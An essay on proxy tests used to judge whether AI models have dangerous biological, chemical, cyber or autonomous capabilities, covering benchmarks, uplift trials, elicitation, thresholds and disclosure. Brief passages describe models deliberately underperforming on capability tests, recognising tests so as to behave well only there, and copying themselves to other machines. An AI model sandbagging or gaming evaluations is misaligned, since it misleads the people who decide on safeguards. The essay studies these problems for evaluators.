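# Disclosing the proxy tests used to evaluate dangerous AI capabilities

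## What proxy tests are and why evaluators use them

A proxy test is a test that evaluators of AI systems run in place of a hazardous task they cannot measure directly, called the target task. Government institutes and the companies that build the most capable AI models use proxy test scores to infer whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it could do dangerous things with no human directing it.

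*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a developer that wants to know whether its model can help an amateur build a bioweapon. Evaluators can't give an amateur the model and wait to see whether they build a weapon, but they can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on the laboratory work. The result measures test performance, and it is evidence about weapons only to the extent that passing the test correlates with being able to do the work.

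### Why nobody runs the target task

The usual reason for using a proxy test is that a direct test would be dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe to deploy, proposes safe "proxy tasks" for this reason. Its example replaces a direct test of bioweapon development with a set of questions related to bioweapons and a threshold of 50% accuracy. If a direct test gave a positive result, the evaluator would have a weapon or would have taught someone to make one. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that testing the full risk raises legal as well as safety problems, both in offensive cyber work and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Even the most realistic simulations therefore often rely on proxies.

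Evaluators cannot stage an attack, and real attacks on this scale are too rare to supply the data. Shah and colleagues also point out that developers cannot wait for severe harms to happen before deciding how to prevent them.

Time and money also influence which proxy evaluators pick. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that large studies with human participants can take months, while new models appear almost weekly. According to the Frontier Model Forum, evaluators can finish a comparison on mostly automated question sets within days. A published evaluation may therefore use a weak proxy because a better one would have been slow, rather than unsafe.

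### The kinds of proxy and what each leaves out

The cheapest kind of proxy test is a set of knowledge questions. One example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a standard test that lets people compare models. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 four-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost over $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants wrote down how an attacker might use a model, then wrote questions that such an attacker might face. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

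WMDP tests knowledge as a proxy for the ability to act, and it tests less sensitive knowledge as a proxy for the hazardous kind, because a public list of hazardous questions would help attackers. Li and colleagues collected questions whose content is a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of the hazardous knowledge, meaning research that comes before the dangerous step, material close to the edge of a sensitive topic, or one part of a larger whole. In their reading, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help, but a model with a high score may still be unable to put its knowledge together into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

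They also compared the public biology questions with 122 others they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. They ran two open models on both sets, before and after a procedure for erasing hazardous knowledge. The larger model, Yi-34B, dropped from 76.3% to 30.9% on the public questions, where guessing yields 25%, and both models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for secret questions of the same format, but it covers only biology and doesn't show what anyone could do in a laboratory.

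*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, states that the biology part of WMDP does not measure biological risk directly, since real assistance may also require working with images and using software tools. Models can also sometimes answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using patterns in how the options look, so the study also scored models on 1,076 of the questions by rating each answer separately instead of showing the choices side by side. Knowledge tests also become less informative over time. Scores are inflated when test items leak into a model's training data (contamination), and a test can no longer tell models apart once they all score very high (saturation).

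Laboratory troubleshooting questions are closer to practical laboratory work. Evaluators describe a problem with an experiment and ask for the cause or the remedy, which people usually learn from practice rather than textbooks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that the best model answered 43.8% of questions correctly on one such test in virology, against 22.1% for virologists answering within their own specialities. The second figure is a human baseline, the score of a described group of people on the same test. These questions still do not test manual skill. A model's ability to identify the fault in an experiment does not show that a novice could carry out the repair, and Chan and colleagues caution that the score does not establish an ability to complete an experiment from start to finish.

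Agent tasks with harmless materials test what a model can do as well as what it knows. An agent is a model that can use software tools over many steps. In one task from *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), the agent must write a program that makes a laboratory robot carry out a routine DNA procedure, and a computer checks the program. Nine human experts, who had up to five hours, averaged 0.20 out of 1, while two models scored perfectly in all ten of their runs. Liu and colleagues then tried an earlier model's programs on a real robot with an ordinary commercial kit, passing error messages back to the model until each program ran. The procedure worked in all three attempts. These results show much more than a quiz can, but they cover a single step under favourable conditions, and the benchmark's three tasks together do not cover every step on the path to harm.

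*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, warns that safety claims about a bare model are not valid evidence about a research system built around it. An agent test partly addresses this problem, but it covers only the tools that the evaluator supplied.

In cybersecurity, tests can come even closer to the real activity. Evaluators build simulated computer networks, or single isolated machines, and let the model attack them. Often the exercise is a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the attacker proves success by retrieving hidden text. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a graded series of tests that runs from multiple-choice questions, through capture-the-flag challenges, to a task in which the model writes attack code and an automatic grader runs it against a target program. In that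 last task, the model does what a real attacker would do, but against an artificial target. Artificial targets contain only what their builders put there, while real organisations have staff who may notice an intruder. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that capture-the-flag exercises reflect limited aspects of real threats.

The same framework estimates whether a model could copy itself onto other machines by combining its success rates on the sub-tasks that copying would involve. This requires the further assumption that a model that can do each sub-task separately would also be able to put them together.

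An uplift study puts people into the test. It is an experiment comparing people who have AI help with people who have only ordinary resources such as a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a simple ratio for the result:

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without AI)

A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means performance rose fivefold. If people without AI score zero, the ratio is undefined, and the authors treat this as a warning flag because the AI has let people do something they could not do at all without it. They also want a third group of results, from the AI working alone, to distinguish real collaboration from a person merely passing on the model's answer.

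Participants in an uplift study do harmless work that resembles part of the hazardous work. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 153 people attempted such tasks in a laboratory, and those who had AI showed no significant gain in completion. What these studies leave out can bias the result in either direction. The organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find, so the study may make the work look easier than it is. Conversely, the Frontier Model Forum warns that a null result may come from the study's design or from too few participants. Chan and colleagues add that uplift figures from written tests, computer-based tasks and physical laboratory work should not be compared directly.

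### From threat model to decision

A developer who wants to base a decision on any kind of proxy has to follow the same chain of reasoning. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the workflow in four steps: identify the ways a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, try to get the model to do those tasks, and act if it can. The chain has six steps when the intermediate judgements are included. One example is a developer worried that its model could help novices make biological weapons.

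1. Threat model: a description of who might cause harm, by what route, and what help from AI would matter. Suppose the developer's advisers believe that novices mostly fail for want of laboratory skill.
2. Capability: what the model would have to be able to do to remove that obstacle. Here, it would have to guide a novice through laboratory work.
3. Proxy: a test for that capability that evaluators can safely run, such as troubleshooting questions about harmless experiments.
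4. Score: the model's result, preferably next to a human baseline. It depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra training and computing time that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised results on a cyber benchmark by up to 20 times.
5. Threshold: the score that changes the conclusion. Below a rule-out threshold, evaluators conclude that the dangerous capability is absent; above a rule-in threshold, they conclude that it is present.
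6. Decision: release the model, add safeguards, run a more demanding test, or hold the model back.

An error early in the chain carries through to the end. If the advisers are wrong about laboratory skill, a model could fail every troubleshooting question and still help an attacker in some way that nobody tested. The capability can also be defined too vaguely to test. Shah and colleagues note that nobody can design a test for "meaningfully" helping an amateur until someone settles how much help is meaningful and which weapons count.

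Construct validity is the degree to which a proxy test measures the capability it is meant to measure. A troubleshooting test has little construct validity if a model can score well by recalling published papers. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test's conditions. The robot task might measure a real skill well but still predict little about what would happen in a poorly equipped room with no commercial kit.

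### Who relies on the result

The developer is the first to rely on a proxy test. Whoever approves a release needs to know how close the score came to the threshold, how uncertain the score is, and whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do. They can ask the testers directly.

Governments need results they can compare across developers and some idea of how soon a worrying capability might arrive. Comparison is hard at present because companies that make similar promises about measuring uplift use different tasks, criteria and reporting practices, as Vaccaro and colleagues found. Some official bodies see more than the public does. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details with outside organisations such as national AI safety institutes.

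A customer, such as a company building a product on someone else's model, wants to know whether the evaluators tested the version it is buying, with tools and safeguards like the ones it will use.

Everyone else depends on the model report, also called a system card or model card, which a developer issues with a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for such reports and argues that they should give outsiders, including specialists who might spot a mistake in the test, the evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little. The paper cites Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars as a warning about safety evidence that outsiders cannot examine. But publishing everything is risky because some test details are an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. For those details, the paper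 recommends an attestation, which is a statement by an independent party that it has seen and checked what was withheld from the public.

### Three separate failures

Readers of a model report may be unable to judge its conclusion for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

Readers may not know which proxy the developer used. A report that claims low biological risk based on "internal evaluations" could be relying on a quiz or on a year of laboratory trials. Vaccaro and colleagues complain of private testing campaigns that produce only terse summaries. Naming the test and describing its type would fix this.

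Outsiders may know which proxy test was used but not how the evaluators ran it, so even a familiar name can mislead them. In its report on the o3 model, for example, OpenAI used a version of ProtocolQA, a published benchmark on laboratory protocols, but changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended to make the test harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that changes like this can improve a test, but outsiders cannot follow them without good documentation, and scores on the altered version cannot be compared with scores on the original. Unstated prompting, tools or safeguards cause the same problems, which evaluators can fix by describing their methods more fully.

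Or they may know both, but nobody has checked the proxy against the target task or anything close to it. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, says that benchmark validity is "often under-assessed". A developer could publish every question, prompt and grading rule without solving this problem. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state openly that they are assuming their proxies are valid, and to justify that assumption to outside experts. That would at least show readers what remains unverified, but verifying it takes experiments that compare proxy scores with performance on more realistic tasks.

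## How a proxy score supports a claim about danger

Evaluators may conclude from a low proxy score that a model cannot do the target task. This follows only if success on the proxy is necessary for the task, so that any model able to do the task would also pass the test. They may conclude from a high score that the model can do the task, which follows only if success on the proxy is close to sufficient, so that a model that passes has nearly everything the task requires. A test can easily meet one condition without the other. For example, a model probably needs to be able to follow written laboratory instructions to coach a novice through an experiment, but that ability alone may not make it a good coach.

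### When a low score rules out danger

Barnett and Thiergart call the necessity condition "proxy task validity". A proxy is valid if a system that fails it cannot succeed at the more complex dangerous task either. The condition does not hold if the dangerous task can be done in a way the evaluators did not anticipate. For example, an attacker who can hire a trained technician does not need the model's help with troubleshooting and might want it only for planning. If the model failed troubleshooting questions, that would then be reassuring about lone novices but not about anyone with skilled help.

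In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that developers can more easily justify the condition that a proxy ability is necessary for harm when the risk is misuse by people than when it is AI systems acting on their own. For misuse, evaluators have to understand the possible routes to harm at least as well as the attackers do, which takes a lot of specialist knowledge but is possible in principle. They would struggle most with state attackers because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, governments classify information about what such attackers can do. An autonomous system might cause the harm in a way that no person would, without being competent at the proxy tasks at all, and it is unclear how evaluators could show that a proxy is necessary in that case.

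Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions for tests of an existing model: the proxy task is valid, the evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, and they have brought out the model's full capability. If any of these is false, a model's failure on the test is poor evidence of safety, so Barnett and Thiergart want developers to justify all three.

### Why a high score is weaker evidence

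Very few proxy tests come close to being sufficient evidence that a model is dangerous. In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Luca Righetti (2024) imagines the head of an AI company who wants to know whether a new model could teach a layperson to make a bioweapon. The company first sets hard biology questions. On one such test from the UK AI Safety Institute, models did as well as doctoral students who had an hour per question and could look up anything. But those questions test only knowledge, so the company next tests the model's troubleshooting. If a later model passes that test too, a layperson may still not know what to ask it. The company could then run a laboratory study with novices, but experts could still raise credible objections to the result.

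Righetti calls this a "weird one-directionality" because a model that fails one of these tests is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. He worries that companies will keep replacing each passed test with a slightly harder one, until models match experts on every available test and decision-makers still find the evidence too weak to act on. He suggests working backwards from a test that would provide close to sufficient evidence. In his example, non-experts get $50,000, a secure laboratory and about three months to complete an entire project with a relatively harmless virus. Half of them have AI and half have only the internet. He concedes that people might still disagree about whether a success rate of 5% or 50% would justify drastic action.

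Later results fit his account. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure if they used an AI model instead of the internet alone. But the laboratory trial that Chan and colleagues describe, which used models from mid-2025, found no significant gain. The two studies are not directly comparable, and models have improved since, but together they suggest that being able to write a feasible plan was not enough to succeed in the laboratory.

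Whether a model's help is sufficient also depends on who is using it. CSIS compares an attacker's existing resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place. A model that supplies one more rung could help a well-equipped laboratory a great deal but hardly help a novice who lacks the other rungs.

Some authors appear to hold the opposite of Righetti's view. Barnett and Thiergart argue that passing a test conclusively shows that a model has a capability, while failing one never establishes an upper limit on what the model can do. *Safety Cases* likewise treats a dangerous capability as easy to demonstrate but hard to rule out.

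I think most of this disagreement comes from running together the proxy and the target task.

A model that passes a proxy test can do the proxy task, but it may not be able to do the target task. If a model cannot do a proxy task that the target task requires, it cannot do the target task either. But failing the test doesn't prove that the model cannot do the proxy task, because it might have passed with better elicitation. Righetti's asymmetry therefore holds only where the elicitation was good.

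It also matters who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, observe that Righetti assumes policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil, who have proposed international controls on AI, want developers to prove that it is safe. If developers had to do so, an ambiguous pass could be enough to hold a model back.

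### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the amount by which a result should change someone's mind. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that it could do the target task. Suppose also that 95% of dangerous models pass the proxy test, and so do 50% of harmless ones. If the model fails:

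P(dangerous | fail) = (0.20 × 0.05) ÷ (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.50) = 0.01 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 2.4%

If it passes:

P(dangerous | pass) = (0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.50) = 0.19 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 32%

Failing the proxy test divides the odds that a model is dangerous by ten, while passing does not quite double them. Righetti describes this asymmetry, but it depends on how often dangerous and safe models pass. Suppose passing the proxy is less necessary for danger than the evaluators believed, and only 70% of dangerous models pass. A fail then leaves a 13% chance of danger, more than five times as high as before, although the model's score and the threshold are the same.

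Saturation removes the evidence altogether. If 95% of harmless models pass as well, a pass leaves the probability at 20%, exactly where it started.

| Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 2.4% | 32% |
| 70% | 50% | 13% | 26% |
| 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |

A reader who does not know these rates cannot tell which row applies, and so cannot interpret the score.

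*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same argument about tests that try to provoke harmful outputs. Suppose one procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, while a second succeeds against 90% and 10%. Five failures of the first procedure are weaker evidence of safety than one failure of the second. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, evaluators need a positive control, a reference model that definitely has the capability. According to Kaur, who works at a security company's research laboratory, developers routinely build such models but almost never report the rate. For weapons, nobody can confirm that a reference model is dangerous without running the target task, so evaluators have to estimate the rate from expert judgement or by comparison with more realistic tests.

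Even a 2.4% probability of danger may be too high. Kaur derives the acceptable odds by comparing the harm of releasing a dangerous model with the harm of an unnecessary delay. A regulator who considers such a release 100 times as harmful as the delay should accept odds of danger no higher than 1 to 100. In the first row of the table, a fail leaves the odds at 1 to 40, so the regulator would want more evidence before allowing the release.

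### Precursor proxies

Developers also want warning before a dangerous capability appears, because safeguards take time to prepare. In principle, they can get it by testing for precursors. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) defines precursory capabilities as smaller components that a model needs before it can acquire a more dangerous capability. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes arranging these components in zones that lead up to a red line, and having developers tell government institutes about each component as soon as internal tests find it.

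Shah and colleagues describe how developers create a safety buffer by choosing a test result that suggests a model is still some distance from the dangerous threshold, and starting to prepare safeguards once a model gets that result. Developers may measure that distance in months or in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Google DeepMind's alert threshold for CBRN risks works in roughly this way. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold, and that the company placed the model below the critical level but still took precautions.

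A model that passes a precursor test need not be able to do the target task, because a pass only means that the developer should get ready. But a fail has to justify carrying on, and Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions this requires. Evaluators must have considered the routes to harm that future models could use, chosen valid proxies for the precursor capabilities, and fully elicited those capabilities. They must also track everything that makes models more capable, including computing power, data quality and design changes, and be able to use this information to make accurate forecasts.

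The other two assumptions concern the precursor itself. One is that the dangerous capability cannot appear without it. This seems plausible in some cases. For example, a model will probably be able to write basic programs before it can hide a back door in complicated code. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can currently justify the assumption rigorously, because researchers do not understand well enough how capabilities arise. A developer can partly avoid the problem by using an easier version of the final test as the precursor, since a model that passes the hard version should also pass the easy one.

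The gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability must also be long enough for someone to notice and respond. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways it could be too short. Evaluators might test so rarely that a model acquires both capabilities between tests. Or a single improvement might produce both at once, so even frequent testing would give no warning. A thorough test before release could still catch the danger of misuse, but a misaligned autonomous system could do harm earlier, during training or internal use by its developer.

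### Weak elicitation and false reassurance

A model can fail a test because it lacks the capability or because the evaluators did not bring the capability out. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw on the cyber benchmark behind the twentyfold gain that Shah and colleagues cite. That score greatly understated the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart report that another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

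Weak elicitation lowers the share of dangerous models that pass, which is one way to get from the first row of the table to the second. It would probably also make more harmless models fail, but that doesn't fix the test. If the pass rates dropped to 70% for dangerous models and 30% for harmless ones, a model that failed would have about a 10% chance of being dangerous, four times the original figure.

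Righetti's own example of a reassuring fail may understate what models can do. In 2024 the research organisation FutureHouse found that models did much worse than doctoral-level researchers on troubleshooting questions, but, as Righetti acknowledges in a note, the researchers could use tools and the models could not. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that models came close to a danger threshold with little elicitation, and rightly warns that they may already exceed it with more.

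Nobody has settled how much elicitation is enough. For misuse, Shah and colleagues suggest matching what a motivated attacker could achieve, and evaluators have some advantages over attackers, such as access to versions of the model without safety training. For autonomous systems, evaluators would have to find the limit of what the model can do, and the model might deliberately underperform. *Safety Cases* proposes checking for hidden ability by briefly training the model on human demonstrations of the proxy task. Barnett and Thiergart reply that this cannot work for abilities beyond those of humans, since there are no demonstrations to train on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

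### Why thresholds should come before the test

The pass rates in the worked example depend on the passing score the evaluators choose. If the passing score is low, nearly all dangerous models pass, so a fail is good evidence of safety. Setting it high makes most harmless models fail, so a pass becomes better evidence of danger. The rule-out threshold on a test will therefore usually be lower than the rule-in threshold, and scores between the two support neither conclusion.

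If a developer sets the danger threshold after seeing a model's score, it can always set it just above that score. Dangerous and harmless models would then pass equally often, and a pass would be no more informative than one on a saturated test. Kaur and Vaccaro et al. both recommend preregistration, in which evaluators record their methods and criteria before they collect data. Vaccaro et al. want government institutes to hold these records securely when the details are sensitive. For uplift studies, they propose that evaluators decide in advance what effect would be worrying, such as a fivefold improvement, and recruit enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

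A threshold fixed early can still be a poor one. An OpenAI study that Righetti cites treated a score of at least 8 out of 10 from an expert judge as a sign of increased concern, but the researchers admitted that they had picked the number fairly arbitrarily and that it depended heavily on who was judging. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) asks evaluators to justify the threshold separately from the choice of tasks, and sets different thresholds for different kinds of attacker.

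Some developers prefer to keep more discretion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks, names two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but, unlike earlier versions, does not specify in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed them. There is a reasonable case for this, since tests saturate and a list of them can soon be out of date. But without those details, it is much harder for an outsider to know whether a different score would have changed the conclusion.

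### Whether many imperfect proxies are enough

A developer could accept all these criticisms and still argue that the dozen proxies it runs are unlikely all to be wrong, which is a good argument if their errors are independent. Suppose a model fails three tests, each with the pass rates from the first row of the table. If a dangerous model that fails one test is no more likely to fail the others, the chance of danger drops to about 1 in 4,000. If the tests share their errors completely, the second and third add no information, and the chance of danger is still 2.4%.

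*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives a more extreme case. It starts from even odds that an AI system is misaligned, and supposes that a misaligned system would misbehave in 1% of tests, independently each time. If the system behaves well in about 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. But a system that can recognise tests might behave well in all of them, which would make the calculation worthless. The same applies to a model that deliberately fails capability tests.

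Proxy tests can share errors without any deception. If the threat model leaves out a route to harm, every proxy based on it will miss that route, and a team that elicits a model's capabilities poorly on one test will probably do so on the next. Similar test formats can also cause shared errors. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. None of these question sets can measure manual skill, however many a developer runs.

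Liu and colleagues recommend combining tests more deliberately, so that each task matches one step on a pathway to harm. Suppose there are five such tests with independent errors, and that dangerous models again pass each one 95% of the time and harmless models 50%. A model that passes all five has an 86% chance of being dangerous, which is far stronger evidence than a single pass. But a dangerous model has a 23% chance of failing at least one test by mistake, so a developer who treats any single fail as proof of safety would clear that share of dangerous models. And if general knowledge of biology lets the same harmless models pass all five tests, passing all five is only slightly stronger evidence of danger than passing one.

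The results of separate steps are also hard to add up, because the steps may interact. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails every component might pick up what it lacks while working on the whole task. Developers would do better to choose proxies that are likely to go wrong for different reasons. A laboratory study with novices adds more to a set of quizzes than another quiz would, even if it takes months longer.

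## How well proxies predict the real task

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models that do well on written biology tests also help novices with practical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, attempting the main steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The randomised trial was the largest of its kind when it appeared, and it is the best available check on whether written proxy tests predict anything closer to the target task.

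In one randomized trial, 77 participants could use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The AI group could choose among current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. All participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

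Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks (the three core tasks plus pipetting and measuring RNA), but chance could plausibly explain each difference. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with it and 55.3% without it. Among people who attended nearly every session, that gap was wider (79.7% versus 62.5%) and statistically significant. AI users also got further through the procedures, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

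### The gap between written and laboratory results

The models in the trial had excellent scores on written tests. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, notes in a 2026 commentary for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Participants in the AI group could use o3 from the first day.

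Most experts expected AI to help people with laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the results were known. The median forecasts were that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%.

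The gap probably isn't only due to novices failing to get good answers from the models. A second study from the same period, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave novices similar models and eight sets of written and coding tasks. On the virology test where o3 had done so well, novices averaged 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI averaged 22.2%. Only ten novices took the written tests, each alternating between having AI and not having it, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the novices could plainly get useful answers about virology.

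| What the novices did | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Written virology questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 27.7% average score | 5.1% average score |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 68.8% succeeded | 55.3% succeeded |
| All three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 5.2% succeeded | 6.6% succeeded |

Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy across all tasks rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, a factor of roughly 3.5. They describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

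On a molecular biology test, a model working alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. So novices get less out of a model by asking it questions than a written test of the model would suggest, and they may get even less when they have to act on the answers.

Hong and colleagues' records show that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. More use might not have helped, though, since heavier users were no more successful at growing cells.

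A model's high written score was therefore far from enough for novices to succeed in the laboratory. The trial cannot establish whether a good written score is necessary, because participants had no weak models for comparison.

It also provides little evidence about skilled users. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a project with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 tried to make a routine DNA-copying procedure more efficient. The model proposed changes over several rounds of real experiments and introduced a new mechanism. The task differed from the one most of the novices failed, and OpenAI was reporting on its own model, but the result suggests that the same written score may predict more when competent people do the lab work.

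### What the wide interval leaves open

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Only nine people finished in total, so the trial had little power to detect a difference. They calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

A statistical model fitted after the trial to the results of all five tasks estimates that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI reducing a novice's chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubling it.

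This result makes very large effects unlikely, but it doesn't settle whether AI helped. The same model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least a little, but the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that evaluators should not treat "no significant difference" as a finding of safety. They recommend an equivalence test, in which evaluators state in advance how large an effect would matter and then check whether the data exclude it. Their example of a worrying effect is a fivefold improvement, and the top of the interval is well below five. That is reassuring, though not for a developer worried about a doubling, and Hong and colleagues built this model after the low completion rates had become clear.

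Small gains might also accumulate. If a project had five independent steps and AI made each one 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of finishing would rise about fivefold. The trial shows little sign of this, since the estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, but a project with more steps might show a larger effect.

The laboratory work was itself a proxy. The virus was harmless, and the organisers simplified the DNA assembly and split the work into separate tasks. After the trial ended, but before they knew who had used AI, they lowered the passing mark for virus production fivefold because of limits in the materials they had provided. A real attacker would also have to find a laboratory and materials, and might get AI help with that. They could study in the evenings, which the trial's rules prohibited, and would have newer models. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against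 treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

### Other trials, including newer models

Laboratory trials are rare. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier ones. One, with eight participants, found no evidence of uplift. The other, with ten, had results favouring AI use but was too small to support a conclusion. Righetti says the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that developers released four frontier models while it was running.

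Trials of written plans are more common, and some have found larger effects. Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate nine published evaluations of people attempting harmful or related tasks with AI. The ratio of performance with AI to performance without it was 0.94 in an early exercise by the research institute RAND and 1.15 in an OpenAI study of 100 people, neither statistically significant. Anthropic later reported a significant ratio of 2.5 for plans written with Claude Opus 4. Some of this increase probably reflects progress from one generation of models to the next.

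But the numbers are not stable enough to say how much. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 2.1 for such plans, and a later report gave 1.5 for the same model. Four of the nine entries have no sample size, and only one study released its data. Nobody tested these plans in a laboratory, so a ratio of 2.5 means only that reviewers gave higher scores. The 2025 trial is a good reason not to assume that more people would have succeeded.

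Tests of newer models have not settled how well proxies predict the real task. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus using either Beam or Kimi K3, a model from another company. Reviewers looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain, and the Beam group scored lower. This result bears on whether releasing Beam would add to a risk Kimi K3 already poses. However, comparing two AI models cannot show how much either one helps beyond the internet, and nobody tested the plans. Reflection says its laboratory trials, intended for more capable models, are at an early stage.

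### Expert judgement and a similarity score

Evaluators cannot compare a biological proxy with the target task, so they need indirect evidence that it is valid, which they could get by asking experts how closely the two resemble each other. When Parry and colleagues did something like this, most of their forecasters thought that success on the trial's tasks would correlate strongly with the ability to construct a disease-causing virus. The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group finished. Given that result, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

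These experts regarded the trial as relevant to the real danger, though a fivefold effect in the laboratory only about doubled their estimate of the risk. They may well be right, but many of them had just overestimated how novices would perform on tasks that virologists know intimately. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, so familiarity with a task apparently doesn't ensure good judgment about who can do it.

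Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more formal version of expert judgement. Experts would rate each task on 18 dimensions covering the thinking it requires, the knowledge, the resources, and the risks. A formula would then turn the ratings into a similarity score:

S = Σ(w × p × t) ÷ [Σ(w × p) × Σ(w × t)]

Here p is the proxy's rating on a dimension, t is the target task's rating, and w is the weight given to that dimension. A second formula converts similarity into the probability that the proxy is valid:

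P(valid) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁S))

The worked example compares designing a harmless protein procedure with planning how to acquire sensitive biological materials, and gives S = 0.78 and a predicted validity of 0.88.

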